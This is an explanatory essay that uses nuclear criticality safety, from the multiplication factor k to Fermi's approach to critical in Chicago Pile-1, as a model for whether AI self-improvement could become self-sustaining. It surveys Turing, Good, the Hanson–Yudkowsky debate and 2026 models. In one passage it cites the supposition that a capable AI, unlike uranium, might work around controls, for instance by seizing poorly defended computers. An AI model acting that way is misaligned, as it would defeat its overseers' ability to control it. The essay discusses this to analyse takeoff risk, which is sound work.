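# Nuclear criticality safety limits as a model for staying below self-sustaining AI feedback

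## What keeps a chain reaction going, and what would keep AI progress going

Nuclear criticality safety is the branch of engineering that prevents accidental chain reactions in uranium and plutonium at fuel factories, reprocessing plants, laboratories and storage vaults. Engineers use one number, the multiplication factor, to predict whether a chain reaction in a given tank or stack of material will die away or grow. Economists and AI researchers have lately looked for a similar number for AI progress. AI systems now help with the research that produces better AI systems, and if that help is strong enough, progress could keep speeding up without any further push from outside. Nuclear plants have some eighty years of practice in staying below this kind of threshold, so they are an obvious place to look for a model, though how well it fits depends on how the two feedback loops work.

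### One neutron and the factor k

A chain reaction begins when a neutron strikes a nucleus of uranium-235 or plutonium-239 and the nucleus splits. This splitting, called fission, releases energy, radiation and new neutrons, on average about 2.5 for uranium-235 and about 3 for plutonium-239. Each new neutron may bounce off several nuclei, changing direction and sometimes speed, before it escapes from the material (leakage) or a nucleus absorbs it. Some nuclei absorb the neutron without splitting, which is called capture. The chain continues only when the absorbing nucleus splits.

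Schlesser (1992), in *Nuclear Criticality Safety*, notes for a training course at Los Alamos National Laboratory, follows 100 neutrons through pieces of uranium-235 metal on a bench. If half of them leak out, 50 remain. About one in five of those ends in capture, which removes 10, and the other 40 cause fissions. At 2.5 neutrons per fission, they yield 100 new neutrons, exactly replacing the original 100. If the pieces are moved closer together so that only 40 neutrons leak, capture removes 12 of the remaining 60, the other 48 cause fissions, and the next generation numbers 120.

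The ratio of one generation to the one before it is the multiplication factor, k. It was 1.0 in the first arrangement and 1.2 in the second. Put in terms of fissions, k is the average number of new fissions that one fission causes. It is a product:

k = (share of neutrons that do not leak) × (share of absorptions that cause fission) × (neutrons per fission)

With the figures above, k is (1 − leakage) × 0.8 × 2.5, or twice the share of neutrons that do not leak. The same uranium can therefore have a k anywhere from near 0 to near 2, depending on how it is arranged and what surrounds it. Below 1, the system is subcritical and the reaction dies away. At 1, it is critical and the reaction holds steady. Above 1, it is supercritical and the reaction grows.

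Small differences in k compound. Starting from 1,000 neutrons, ten generations go as follows:

| Generation | k = 0.9 | k = 1.0 | k = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 900 | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| 2 | 810 | 1,000 | 1,210 |
| 5 | 590 | 1,000 | 1,611 |
| 10 | 349 | 1,000 | 2,594 |

The generation time is the time from one fission to the next. According to a training page from the International Atomic Energy Agency, the average life of a neutron in a reactor can be as short as a ten-millionth of a second. At that speed, the ten generations in the table would take a millionth of a second. In a dilute solution, where neutrons travel slowly, a generation can last about a thousandth of a second, which is still far faster than a person can react. Reactors are controllable only because some neutrons, called delayed neutrons, emerge seconds to tens of seconds after the fission.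 They make up about 0.7 per cent of the total for uranium-235 and 0.3 per cent for plutonium-239, and near k = 1 they determine how fast the reaction changes.

A subcritical system can still be active, which matters for the comparison with AI. In the left-hand column of the table, the original 1,000 neutrons and all their descendants would total 10,000 by the time the chain died out. If an outside source added 100 neutrons in every generation, the population would stay at 1,000, because each generation would produce 900 neutrons and the source would supply the rest. An observer who saw only the steady 1,000 could not tell this system from a critical one until the source was removed and the population began to fall.

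### What moves k

Schlesser lists ten properties of a system that raise or lower k. Most of them change how many neutrons leak out. A larger mass gives a neutron more nuclei to hit before it reaches the surface, and a denser one packs those nuclei closer together. Shape matters just as much, because a sphere has the least surface for its volume and so leaks least. A sphere of plutonium the size of a baseball, surrounded by water, is critical. The same plutonium formed into a rod one centimetre thick and nearly four metres long has a k below 0.1.

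This is why plants keep fissile solutions in narrow pipes and thin flat tanks, which engineers call favourable geometry. It works only while the solution stays in them. At one uranium plant, a worker put a pail under a leaking joint. This was dangerous because the pail gathered the solution into a far more compact shape than the pipes did, so the supervisor posted a rule that leaks must drip onto the floor.

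A small amount of uranium can sustain a chain reaction in a lot of water, because the water slows neutrons down. Neutrons leave a fission at around 13 million metres per second, and collisions with the light hydrogen nuclei in water slow them to about 2,000 metres per second. Engineers call a material that does this a moderator. A slow neutron is roughly a hundred times more likely than a fast one to be absorbed when it meets a uranium-235 nucleus. The critical mass, the amount that will just sustain a chain reaction under stated conditions, is about 50 kilograms for a bare sphere of highly enriched uranium metal, but can be as low as 1.6 kilograms for the same uranium in water.

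Adding water increases the danger only up to a point. With a water jacket around the solution, the critical mass reaches its minimum, about 800 grams, at a concentration near 50 grams of uranium-235 per litre. Further dilution raises the critical mass because the hydrogen absorbs too many neutrons. Below about 11 grams per litre, no quantity of solution will go critical. A plant that evaporates a safe, weak solution may therefore make it unsafe without adding any uranium.

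A system's surroundings also affect k. A reflector is any material that scatters escaping neutrons back in, and a good one on all sides can halve the critical mass. Schlesser describes a uranium sphere whose k rises from 0.8 on an open bench to 1.0 when someone mistakenly encloses it in a thick shell of heavy metal. Flooding is a more common worry, since water can surround equipment without anyone putting it there. Absorbers such as boron and cadmium lower k. In one worked example, two boron atoms for every atom of uranium-235 bring it down from 0.5 to 0.17. Fissile units also exchange neutrons with their neighbours, so a tank that is safe alone can become part of a critical array if enough similar tanks stand too close to it.

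Reactor operators deliberately bring k to 1 and hold it there. Criticality safety covers fissile material outside reactors, where k must always stay below 1. During normal handling, k is typically between 0.1 and 0.8. The aim is to prevent a criticality accident, which *A Review of Criticality Accidents* (McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues, 2000) defines as a release of energy from an accidental chain reaction that sustains itself or grows.

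### The loop in AI research

The AI loop involves people, money and computers rather than just particles. Researchers look for better ways to train AI models. When they find one, the next model is more capable, or equally capable with less computing power. That model then helps find the next improvement by writing code, running experiments or suggesting ideas.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest recent account of this loop. Most of its authors are economists, and the lead author works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. The paper starts from algorithmic efficiency, which rises as the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls. The computing power needed to train a model to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had fallen by a factor of about 700 by 2026.

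Cunningham and colleagues use elasticities to measure whether a gain in efficiency brings further gains, and how large they are. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in an input. The most important one here is the total elasticity of discovery, which is the percentage by which the pace of new improvements rises when algorithmic efficiency is one per cent higher and researchers and computing power are held fixed.

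Two routes contribute to it. One runs directly from past discoveries to new ones. Earlier ideas can help researchers find later ones, but they also leave fewer easy ones to find. This second effect has been strong in industries from farming to semiconductors, where the direct elasticity is well below 1 and growth has stayed steady only because research effort kept increasing. Economists describe this as ideas getting harder to find.

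In the other route, better algorithms make AI models more capable, and more capable models speed up discovery. The strength of this route is the product of those two steps, much as k is a product, so if either step is weak, the whole route is weak. The total elasticity is the sum of both routes. If the direct route contributed 0.4, for example, the route through AI would have to contribute more than 0.6 for the total to exceed 1.

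Gains can be lost from this loop, as neutrons are lost from a chain reaction. A model may improve at tasks unrelated to designing AI, which helps customers but does not feed back into research. Or it may speed up only some of the research work and leave researchers waiting for the rest. Cunningham and colleagues name human judgement, computing power for experiments and for training, and data as inputs that could run short. A shortage of any of them could lower the elasticity as progress continues.

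Both loops have a threshold of 1, but while the neutrons disappear below k = 1, AI keeps improving below a total elasticity of 1, at a declining percentage rate. As a hypothetical example, suppose the first doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes one year and the inputs never grow. With a constant elasticity of 0.9, each doubling takes about 7 per cent longer than the last, and ten doublings take about 14 years. At 1.0, every doubling takes a year, so ten take 10 years. At 1.1, the doublings get shorter, and ten take about seven and a half years.

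A limit that kept the AI loop at 0.9 would not stop progress. In the example, it would still allow a thousandfold gain in efficiency within 15 years. For a while, progress would look similar to progress at 1.1, since the first five doublings take 5.8 years at 0.9 and 4.4 years at 1.1, but the gap would widen later. "Subcritical" AI research would therefore not necessarily be slow or harmless.

In AI progress, the counterpart to the outside source of neutrons is the growing supply of computing power and staff. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power used for training has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and that staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. With inputs growing this quickly, progress would be fast whether the loop was self-sustaining or weak, so we can't tell which it is from speed alone. Their rough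 calculation puts the strength of the loop below 1, the threshold for sustaining itself, for now, but rising.

### Automation, acceleration and explosion

The usual name for AI systems improving AI systems is recursive self-improvement, but the term has several meanings. In a loose sense, it covers any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would include most technologies in history. In a strict sense, which Anthropic researchers adopted in 2026, the technology must have fully automated the process of improving itself. In the most useful sense, which lies between these, AI systems contribute to the research that produces more capable AI systems, with or without human participation. This is already happening, but the term doesn't specify how strong the effect is.

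Cunningham and colleagues largely avoid the name and define the stronger possibilities separately. R&D automatability means that AI can make technological improvements on its own that are at least as good as those of human researchers, at equal cost. Even then, firms might keep their human researchers for a time because of regulation or slow adoption. Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI systems are enough to keep progress speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as human labour or computing power. They use "intelligence explosion" for a mathematical extreme in which capability goes to infinity in finite time.

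These can occur separately, although the British mathematician I. J. Good treated them as stages of a single process in 1965, when he wrote that once a machine could design better machines "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion." That outcome is not certain. A laboratory could hand all its research to AI systems and still find that each improvement was harder to reach than the last, by more than the improved systems could make up for. The total elasticity would then be below 1, and progress would slow. Conversely, a fixed human staff with ever better tools could be enough for self-sustaining acceleration, since the definition allows human labour as long as it does not grow.

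An explosion, in the sense of growth that reaches "infinity in finite time", further requires the elasticity to stay above 1 for ever, which is unlikely in any real process. In the example above, where the elasticity stays at 1.1, each doubling takes about 93 per cent as long as the one before. The doubling times therefore add up to a finite total, and infinitely many doublings would fit into just under 15 years.

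Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts instead, and they give a simple example of how one would end. Suppose training a model has two necessary steps, each using half the computing power, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Progress on that step might accelerate spectacularly. But even if it came to need no computing power at all, the other step would need as much as before, so overall efficiency would at most double. Some techniques also have their own limits. For example, software that already uses its chip at 50 per cent of capacity can improve only by a factor of two.

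A chain reaction in supercritical uranium doesn't grow without limit either. Heat and expansion bring k back down, usually in well under a second and with little damage to the equipment, but by then people nearby may have received a fatal dose of radiation. Because a self-limiting process can do harm before it stops, the absence of a true explosion is a weak argument against guarding the threshold. In AI, the condition that corresponds to k above 1 is self-sustaining acceleration, whether or not AI has fully automated the research and whether or not progress would ever become infinite.

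Nuclear plant staff can calculate k before they move any material, and they control most of what changes it. AI developers have no agreed value for the strength of their feedback loop, and they are trying to build several of the things that could strengthen it. Can they still set a limit below 1 for AI research and keep to it, as nuclear plants do for uranium and plutonium?

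## The comparison from Turing in 1950 to the present

The British mathematician Alan Turing compared thinking machines with chain reactions in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), eight years after the first reactor started up and before the term "artificial intelligence" existed. Nobody had safety limits in mind at first. Turing was answering an objection about originality, based on Ada Lovelace's 1842 statement that Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

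### Turing's pile and Good's explosion

Turing first compared a machine that responds to an idea and then falls quiet to a piano string struck by a hammer. He then compared it to an atomic pile (the early name for a reactor) below critical size, where a neutron entering from outside sets off a disturbance that dies away. In a large enough pile, the disturbance would probably keep growing until it destroyed the pile.

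Turing suggested that most human minds are subcritical, meaning that an idea put to them produces on average less than one idea in reply. He thought a few are supercritical and turn one idea into a whole theory of secondary, tertiary and more remote ideas. Animal minds seemed to him very definitely subcritical. He asked whether a machine could be made supercritical.

Turing's ratio of ideas out to ideas in has the same form as k, but he used it only to suggest that a machine could be original. If minds differ in this ratio, the machines of 1950 might have lacked originality because they were too small or too simple, and a better machine might have it. He did not say how to count ideas, and he called the passage one of his "recitations tending to produce belief" rather than a convincing argument.

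The passage doesn't involve self-improvement either. One idea leads to others inside a single mind, but the mind itself doesn't change. Elsewhere in the paper Turing predicted that machines would soon help write their own programs and foresee the effects of changes in their own structure, but he did not connect this with the pile.

John von Neumann came closer to the later argument in his work on automata, published in 1966 after his death. He wrote that above a critical size, the process by which these abstract machines build other machines could become explosive, with each automaton producing others more complex and more capable than itself.

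Good, who had worked with Turing on early computer designs, based his 1965 prediction of an intelligence explosion on his definition of an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can.

An explosion does not follow from this, because each improvement may be harder to reach than the last. If the second machine is 10 per cent better than the first, the third is 5 per cent better than the second, and every later gain is half the one before, no machine will ever be more than about 21 per cent better than the first. Good's argument contains no quantity to compare with a critical value, so it gives no way to tell an explosion from a series like this one.

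### The first reactor in the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

The reactor comparison entered the argument in late 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on a blog whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that it left everyone else behind, an event they called "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts.

Hanson began with Douglas Engelbart's attempt to build a feedback loop. Engelbart, whose team gave the first public demonstration of the computer mouse in 1968, had set out to make tools that would help his team make better tools. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. The loop existed but was weak, since the tools had not made the team radically more productive, even at improving tools. Hanson's explanation was that a good tool takes a few big insights and thousands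 of small ones, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's team was a poor guide to AI because it improved its tools but not the brains using them. An AI that could rewrite its own design would improve the thing doing the improving. Yudkowsky expected such an AI's progress to be flat below some threshold and explosive above it. According to a later summary of his post *Recursive Self-Improvement*, he thought progress at anything like the human pace was extremely unlikely.

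The two also disagreed about which comparisons were legitimate. In "Abstraction, Not Analogy", Hanson objected to Yudkowsky's contrast between superficial analogies and proper causal models. He argued that every comparison keeps some features of a thing and ignores the rest, and that the choice depends on the purpose. Someone carrying a hammer cares about its weight and volume, while someone hanging it on a wall as decoration cares about its texture and colour. Earlier cases can therefore be informative about a self-improving AI if they share the features that matter for the prediction, even though such an AI will differ from everything before it. Hanson thought the arrival of humans, farming and industry shared those features, since each brought a sudden rise in the rate of growth. Economists had spent decades testing their concepts on cases of this kind.

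Yudkowsky replied the next day that deciding to group farming with self-improving AI already depends on a view of what causes what. He gave the example that one person might predict Socrates' death from hemlock because other people had died after drinking it. Another might predict it from how the poison acts on the junction between nerve and muscle, even if nobody had ever drunk it before. Yudkowsky wanted the second kind of reasoning for something with no close precedent.

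Hanson's post is sometimes useful as a reply to the reactor comparison, but it came five days earlier. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, used the reactor as a case where reasoning from the parts succeeded and extrapolation would have failed. In Chicago in December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team drew a neutron-absorbing rod out of the first reactor in steps. The neutron count levelled off after every step except the last, when the neutron multiplication factor, k, was 1.0006. Yudkowsky wrote that if Fermi had merely assumed that 57 layers of uranium and graphite would behave much like 56, students at the University of Chicago would have been in danger.

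The arithmetic supports him. With 1,000 neutrons at the start and no outside source, there are 994 after ten generations if k is 0.9994 and 1,006 if k is 1.0006. After 10,000 generations, the first case has only two or three neutrons and the second has about 400,000. Someone who watched only the early generations could easily take them for the same process.

In the same post, Yudkowsky conceded that AI could not be directly like a heap of uranium, because every discovery is different and a programmer cannot make the same improvement to the same line of code twice. He thought that at a coarse enough scale one might still ask what an AI's average multiplication factor was, if one improvement kept triggering the next with great regularity.

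Hanson's comments on the post were about the economics of innovation and did not address the reactor, but other readers did. One found nothing in the Fermi story that Hanson would dispute, and added that Hanson, who had a model and a prediction, was the one claiming Fermi's role in the debate. Another replied that Hanson had only drawn a rough line through a few historical events, but that Yudkowsky had not produced a mathematical model either. This second reader thought the story showed only that a sudden takeoff was plausible, which seems a fair verdict on the debate at that point.

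Yudkowsky soon suggested a way to judge the strength of a feedback loop. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a post from December 2008, he discussed the claim that computer chips already improve themselves because engineers design them on computers. He asked how much longer the next generation of chips would take if Intel's engineers could use only computers from 1998, and how much sooner it would arrive if they had computers from 2018, sealed so that nobody could copy the technology inside. He did not claim to know the answers, but one would measure an elasticity in the same way, by changing one input and observing the pace of improvement. Unlike in the Fermi story, the result could count against his view.

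### Fizzle, combustion and explosion

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) made the question explicitly quantitative by asking whether an AI that invests work in improving its own thinking gets enough back to keep the process going. He quoted the philosopher David Chalmers, who had identified the premise Good's argument depends on and named it the proportionality thesis. It holds that, among systems of a certain class, an increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design.

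Yudkowsky suggested thinking of k as the return on investment for neutrons, and he described three possible futures, each with its own metaphorical k.

In the "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1. Many problems in computer science need exponentially more computing power for each equal step in performance, so the return grows only as the logarithm of the work invested. With base-10 logarithms, 1,000 units of work return 3. Reinvesting those 3 raises the return to about 3.001, and further rounds add almost nothing. People in such a world might be able to build machines as gifted as von Neumann but find them not worth the cost.

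In the "intelligence combustion" view, k is slightly above 1. The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades, while people reinvested their discoveries and earnings. On this view, AI joins the economy and gradually raises its growth rate, perhaps until output takes between a month and a year to double. Yudkowsky attributed the view roughly to Hanson, who had not confirmed that the description was fair.

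An "intelligence explosion" requires a k well above 1, and Yudkowsky argued for it from evolution. Human ancestors became much more intelligent without each step requiring exponentially more evolution than the last. The people who invented farming, science and computers also could not use their inventions to make their own brains larger or faster, as an AI could.

The evidence for the last two cases is weak. Steady economic growth does not show that k is near 1, because population also grew and could have sustained the economy's growth, as an outside source can sustain the neutron count in a subcritical pile. The evolutionary argument is based on a single lineage, and natural selection works very differently from engineering. Yudkowsky called his short version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified".

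He also borrowed the distinction between prompt neutrons, which fission releases at once, and delayed ones. The Chicago pile had a k of 1.0006 counting both kinds but only 0.9946 counting prompt neutrons alone, so it needed the delayed ones to sustain the reaction. In AI, a software change that a system can use immediately would count as prompt, and an improvement that has to wait for a new chip factory would count as delayed. This part of the comparison works well, since some gains in AI research feed back much sooner than others.

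In a footnote, Yudkowsky said that he was not arguing by analogy and had chosen the reactor only as a simple process to start from. He named two large differences between the reactor and AI. First, Fermi understood neutrons and uranium well enough to predict when the pile would become critical, and nobody understands the ways of improving an AI's thinking that well. Second, uranium doesn't resist control. If an operator pushes a neutron-absorbing rod into a pile, the bricks will not push it out or rearrange themselves so that it absorbs less. A capable AI pursuing some goal might look for a way round an obstacle, perhaps by taking over poorly defended computers.

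The second difference is more serious for anyone hoping to copy nuclear safety practice. A narrow tank works as a safeguard partly because the fissile solution inside it does not try to escape.

### What a threshold proves

The reactor example shows only that if every round of a process multiplies something by a roughly constant factor, a small change that carries the factor past 1 will switch the long-run outcome from dying out to growing, and the earlier record may give an untrained observer no warning. A long history of smooth technical progress therefore cannot rule out self-sustaining acceleration in AI. It doesn't make that acceleration likely either, because every loop that fades out, including Engelbart's, also has a threshold that it failed to reach.

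Any stronger claim requires facts about AI research, including whether its gains can be added up. Physicists can count neutrons because one neutron is the same as another. But a faster way to train a model and a better way to find bugs may help later research by different amounts and in different areas. A single number for the whole process is meaningful only if researchers have a common unit for these gains, or at least an average that stays stable for a while.

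The comparison also requires a reason to expect the number to rise past 1. Fermi knew that each extra layer raised k by reducing leakage. In AI research, more capable systems strengthen the loop, while the growing difficulty of finding new ideas weakens it. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about which effect would be stronger, and we can't resolve that disagreement from the uranium example.

The importance of crossing the threshold also depends on how long each round of feedback takes. At a k of 1.0006, the neutron population doubles in about 1,155 generations. The Chicago pile took two minutes to go through that many, because delayed neutrons slowed it. If gains in AI research grew by the same factor and each round took an hour, they would double in 48 days. If each round took six months, doubling would take almost 580 years, and the difference between 0.9994 and 1.0006 would not matter in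 practice. With a factor of 1.5, six-month rounds would double the gains in about ten months. Yudkowsky's warning therefore applies best to the case he had in mind, an AI that rewrites its own software within hours or weeks.

A last difficulty is that a multiplication factor k above 1 is not enough to produce the explosion Yudkowsky described, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. A pile with a constant k above 1 and a constant generation time may grow very fast, but its doubling time stays the same. For growth to speed up, either k must keep rising or the rounds must get shorter.

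### Criticality in the models of 2026

In 2026, two researchers used terms from the study of chain reactions in formal models of AI progress. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) defines a reproduction number for AI research, which compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress becomes harder. The number describes the effect of a small extra improvement, not the total amount of progress. That effect grows from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1, and fades if it is below 1, even though ordinary progress continues.

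This removes much of the mismatch between the two thresholds, because the extra push is what dies out below 1. It also brings the comparison back to Turing, who imagined an idea entering a mind from outside and asked whether the disturbance would fade or grow.

Unlike the older picture, Burtsev's model has no fixed capability threshold. Turing's pile became critical when it was large enough, and a reader of the 2008 posts wondered whether an AI might need a certain critical mass of intelligence before it took off. In Burtsev's model, two equally capable AI systems could be on opposite sides of the threshold, depending on how fast their research was getting harder and how much of their work passed testing and went into the next model. A laboratory therefore could not tell which side it was on from its models' test scores alone.

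In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) adopted the term "generation time" for one trip round the feedback loop, citing its use for population growth, disease and nuclear chain reactions. He used it to show that progress cannot become infinite in finite time unless the generation time shortens towards zero. He acknowledged that the term fits AI loosely, because some AI feedback loops have no distinct generations.

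Neither model fully solves the problem of finding a common unit. Ord finds it "remarkably unclear" what measure of AI capability such equations should use, and he points out that many recent models track computational efficiency, which is easier to define than intelligence. Burtsev defines a measure, the fall in the cost of completing a fixed set of research tasks, but direct estimates of the feedback strength and of the growing difficulty of research are still missing, so he chose values to show a range of possible behaviour. By comparison, Fermi had worked out that his pile would become critical between the 56th and 57th layers.

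## How close to critical a nuclear assembly is, and how that is measured

Fermi could predict which layer would make his pile critical because physicists can measure how close an assembly is to critical while it is still safely below that point. They expose the fissile material to a steady source of neutrons and count the resulting neutrons. The material multiplies the source neutrons, and the multiplication grows predictably as k approaches 1.

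### Subcritical multiplication

A single source neutron in a subcritical assembly leads, on average, to k neutrons in the next generation, k² in the one after that, and so on. The total, including the original neutron, is

M = 1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

M is called the subcritical multiplication. If the source emits neutrons at a constant rate, the neutron population settles at a level proportional to M. In the earlier example, where k = 0.9, the original 1,000 neutrons grew to a total of 10,000, so M = 10.

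| k | M | Generations until the population is within 1 per cent of its final level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 44 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 90 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 459 |

Halving the distance between k and 1 doubles M, so the neutron count rises most steeply just below critical. In an example from the U.S. Department of Energy's *Subcritical Multiplication* (1993), part of a training handbook, a source emits 110,000 neutrons per second in a reactor with a k of 0.986. The reactor's total output is 7.86 million neutrons per second, about 71 times the source's.

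The last column of the table matters because people have to wait for the neutron level to settle before they count. Someone who reads the detector too soon after adding material will record a level that is still rising and will think the assembly is further from critical than it is. Delayed neutrons lengthen the wait, which can reach hours when k is very close to 1.

### The approach to critical

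A detector beside an assembly catches only a small share of its neutrons. BME (2020), laboratory notes from the Budapest University of Technology and Economics, gives the count rate as c × S/(1 − k), where S is the source strength and c is a constant that depends on the detector's position and efficiency and on the assembly's make-up.

An experimenter doesn't need to know c or S if both stay the same, because dividing the first count rate by the current one cancels them. If the first count was of the source alone, with no fissile material present, the result is 1/M, which equals 1 − k. On a graph, 1/M is easier to use than M because it falls to zero at the critical point, often in nearly a straight line, while M goes to infinity. Experimenters can extend the line to zero to predict how much material will make the assembly critical.

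In an invented example, a team sets up a source and a detector and records 200 counts per second. They add 10 fuel plates, wait for the count to settle and record 250. Dividing 200 by 250 gives 0.8. A straight line from 1 at no plates through 0.8 at 10 plates reaches zero at 50, so the team expects another 40 plates to make the assembly critical.

Suppose their rule is to add no more than half of the predicted remainder. They add 20 of the 40 plates, count again and draw a new line through the last two points. This line reaches zero at about 46 plates, so they add 8 more and repeat the process.

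| Plates | Counts per second | 1/M | Predicted critical number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 1.000 | – |
| 10 | 250 | 0.800 | 50 |
| 30 | 570 | 0.351 | 46 |
| 38 | 1,290 | 0.155 | 44 |

The next addition would be 3 plates. If the line were straight, adding half of the remainder would double the count. Both of the later additions more than doubled it, so the predicted number fell. If the team had relied on the first line and added 40 plates at once, the assembly would have become critical with about 6 plates still to add. Laboratories run such experiments by remote control, a practice that Schlesser traces to two fatal accidents during assembly by hand.

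### Predictions that come too late

A prediction that is too low only delays the team, but one that is too high may lead them past the critical point. A badly placed detector can make the prediction too high. The value of c stays constant only if the detector always counts the same share of the assembly's neutrons. A detector close to the source but far from the fuel mostly counts neutrons that come straight from the source, and their number does not change as fuel is added.

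Suppose that, of the 200 counts per second at the start, 150 come straight from the source and 50 come by way of the fuel region. When k reaches 0.5, M is 2 and the 50 become 100. The detector then records 250, as in the second row of the table, and the team again predicts 50 plates. But the true value of 1/M is 0.5, not 0.8. If k rises in proportion to the number of plates, the assembly will be critical at 20. The rule of adding half would still allow 20 more plates, for a total of 30, which is well past the critical point.

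Such a curve starts too flat, then drops steeply once fission neutrons outnumber those coming straight from the source. Placing several detectors in different positions makes the error easier to notice, and starting with small steps makes it less dangerous.

The curve can also bend because equal steps do not have equal effects. In another example from the U.S. Department of Energy, operators pull out a control rod 2 inches at a time, and the count rises from 50 per second to 500 after 12 inches. The later points indicate that the reactor will go critical at about 13 inches. A line through the first two points would have reached zero at 22 inches, because the first part of the rod's travel had less effect than the rest.

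Even with a well-placed detector, the measured k differs slightly from the k engineers use in their calculations. Shi, Zhu and Tao (2005), in *Review and Research of the Neutron Source Multiplication Method*, compared two methods on a uranium solution and found that source multiplication gives k for the system with the source in it. For instance, a neutron from a source at the centre is less likely to leak out than an average fission neutron. The difference matters less near critical, where fission produces nearly all the neutrons.

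Students at the Jožef Stefan Institute's training reactor in Slovenia withdraw the neutron source and watch the count to tell whether the assembly is critical or is subcritical and kept steady by the source.

### Chicago Pile-1

Fermi's team built thirty subcritical piles before Chicago Pile-1, the first reactor. *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952) describes how some of them worked. The team put a neutron source near the bottom of the pile and measured how quickly neutron density fell with height. It fell by a factor of about 2.7 every 62.7 centimetres with one brand of graphite, and every 64.5 centimetres with a less absorbent brand. From such distances, the team calculated that k for an endless pile, with no leakage, would be 1.032 with the first brand and 1.039 with the second. They could therefore detect a difference of less than 1 per cent in k without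 building anything close to critical.

According to Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne's Nuclear Science and Technology Legacy*, work on the final pile began on 16 November 1942. The team added no separate neutron source because uranium emits a few neutrons by itself. They placed an indium foil near the centre every night and measured its radioactivity the next morning. They compared the results with readings from a neutron counter elsewhere in the pile.

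Fermi could not simply divide the first count by the current one, because every layer containing uranium added source neutrons as well as fissile material. If k for an infinitely large pile of the same composition were exactly 1, the count at the centre of the actual pile would grow as the square of its effective radius. He therefore divided the squared radius by the count. This ratio would stay constant if the pile's growing size were the only cause of the rise in the count, and would fall to zero at the critical point.

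| Layers | Foil activity (counts per minute) | Squared radius divided by activity |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 |
| 33 | 345 | 178 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 |
| 47 | 1,940 | 52 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 |
| 57 | rises without limit | – |

The count rose almost 300-fold between layers 15 and 54. Size alone would have raised it about 7-fold, and the pile's increasing multiplication accounted for the rest.

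Fermi put the critical point at about the 56th layer. The curve happened to bend so that straight-line forecasts from earlier layers erred on the safe side, predicting criticality too early. A line through the values for layers 33 and 36 reaches zero near layer 51, one through layers 45 and 47 near layer 53, and one through layers 51 and 54 near layer 56. Herbert Anderson, who led the night shift, gave the predicted layer as the 51st in an interview published by Manhattan Project Voices, though he said he did not remember exactly. He may have been thinking of an earlier forecast.

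The team slid neutron-absorbing cadmium strips into slots in the pile well before reaching the critical layer. Once a day they removed the strips, with precautions, to take a measurement. Any one strip could keep even the finished pile subcritical, so the builders could go one layer past the critical size without starting a chain reaction. They laid the last layer on the night of 1 December, locked the control rods in place and waited for Fermi.

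The U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982) gives a timed account of the next day, based on interviews with people who were there. At 10:37 a.m., George Weil pulled the last rod out until 13 feet of it remained in the pile. The count rose and levelled off where Fermi had said it would. Weil pulled the rod out another foot, then six inches, then twice more before 11:30, and the count levelled off each time. At about 11:35, an automatic safety rod dropped in because someone had set its trigger too low, and Fermi sent everyone to lunch.

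In the afternoon, Weil moved the rod to a set point, then out another foot at 2:50, six inches at 3:20 and one more foot at 3:25. Fermi used a slide rule to calculate how fast the count was rising over successive minutes. If the pile had been below critical, the percentage rise per minute would have shrunk as the count neared its new level. The percentage stayed constant, so the growth was exponential and the reaction was sustaining itself. According to the account, this happened at 3:25, though the official time is now 3:36. The team shut the pile down at 3:53.

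The power reached only about half a watt that day, according to OSTI's *CP-1 Goes Critical*, a U.S. government history page. On 12 December, the team ran the pile at about 200 watts and went no higher because of the radiation outside the building.

The builders had also used the counts to correct the design. They had planned a sphere of about 75 layers inside a balloon-cloth tent, from which they could pump out the air if the pile fell short of critical. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, notes that the pile became critical at three quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates required. Fermi concluded that the test piles had given values of k too low by 0.003 or 0.004. That error is several times the 0.0006 by which k in the finished pile exceeded 1 with all the cadmium out, so a team that relied on calculation alone could easily have passed the critical point without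 knowing it.

### What makes k measurable

The method requires something to count. Neutrons are interchangeable, and a detector can register them one at a time.

The source must also be steady, or change in a way that the experimenter can calculate, as it did in the Chicago pile. If the source's output doubles unnoticed, the count rises as much as it would if the distance to critical had halved. Anderson, in *The Legacy of Fermi and Szilard*, recalls that in their earlier work at Columbia University, Fermi usually preferred small radon-beryllium sources to the university's cyclotron, because they were reliable, though weaker, and the cyclotron often broke down.

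A series of counts can be used to make a forecast only if the same physics applies every time. This held very closely in Chicago, where the main disturbance to the running pile was a change in atmospheric pressure, which an operator could correct for by moving a rod one or two centimetres. The experimenters must also be able to stop adding material and hold the system below critical for as long as the measurement takes.

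AI research meets these conditions poorly because it has no common unit, its outside inputs are growing fast, and its discoveries differ from one another. Developers could in principle hold their inputs steady while someone measured the feedback loop, but competition gives them a strong reason not to.

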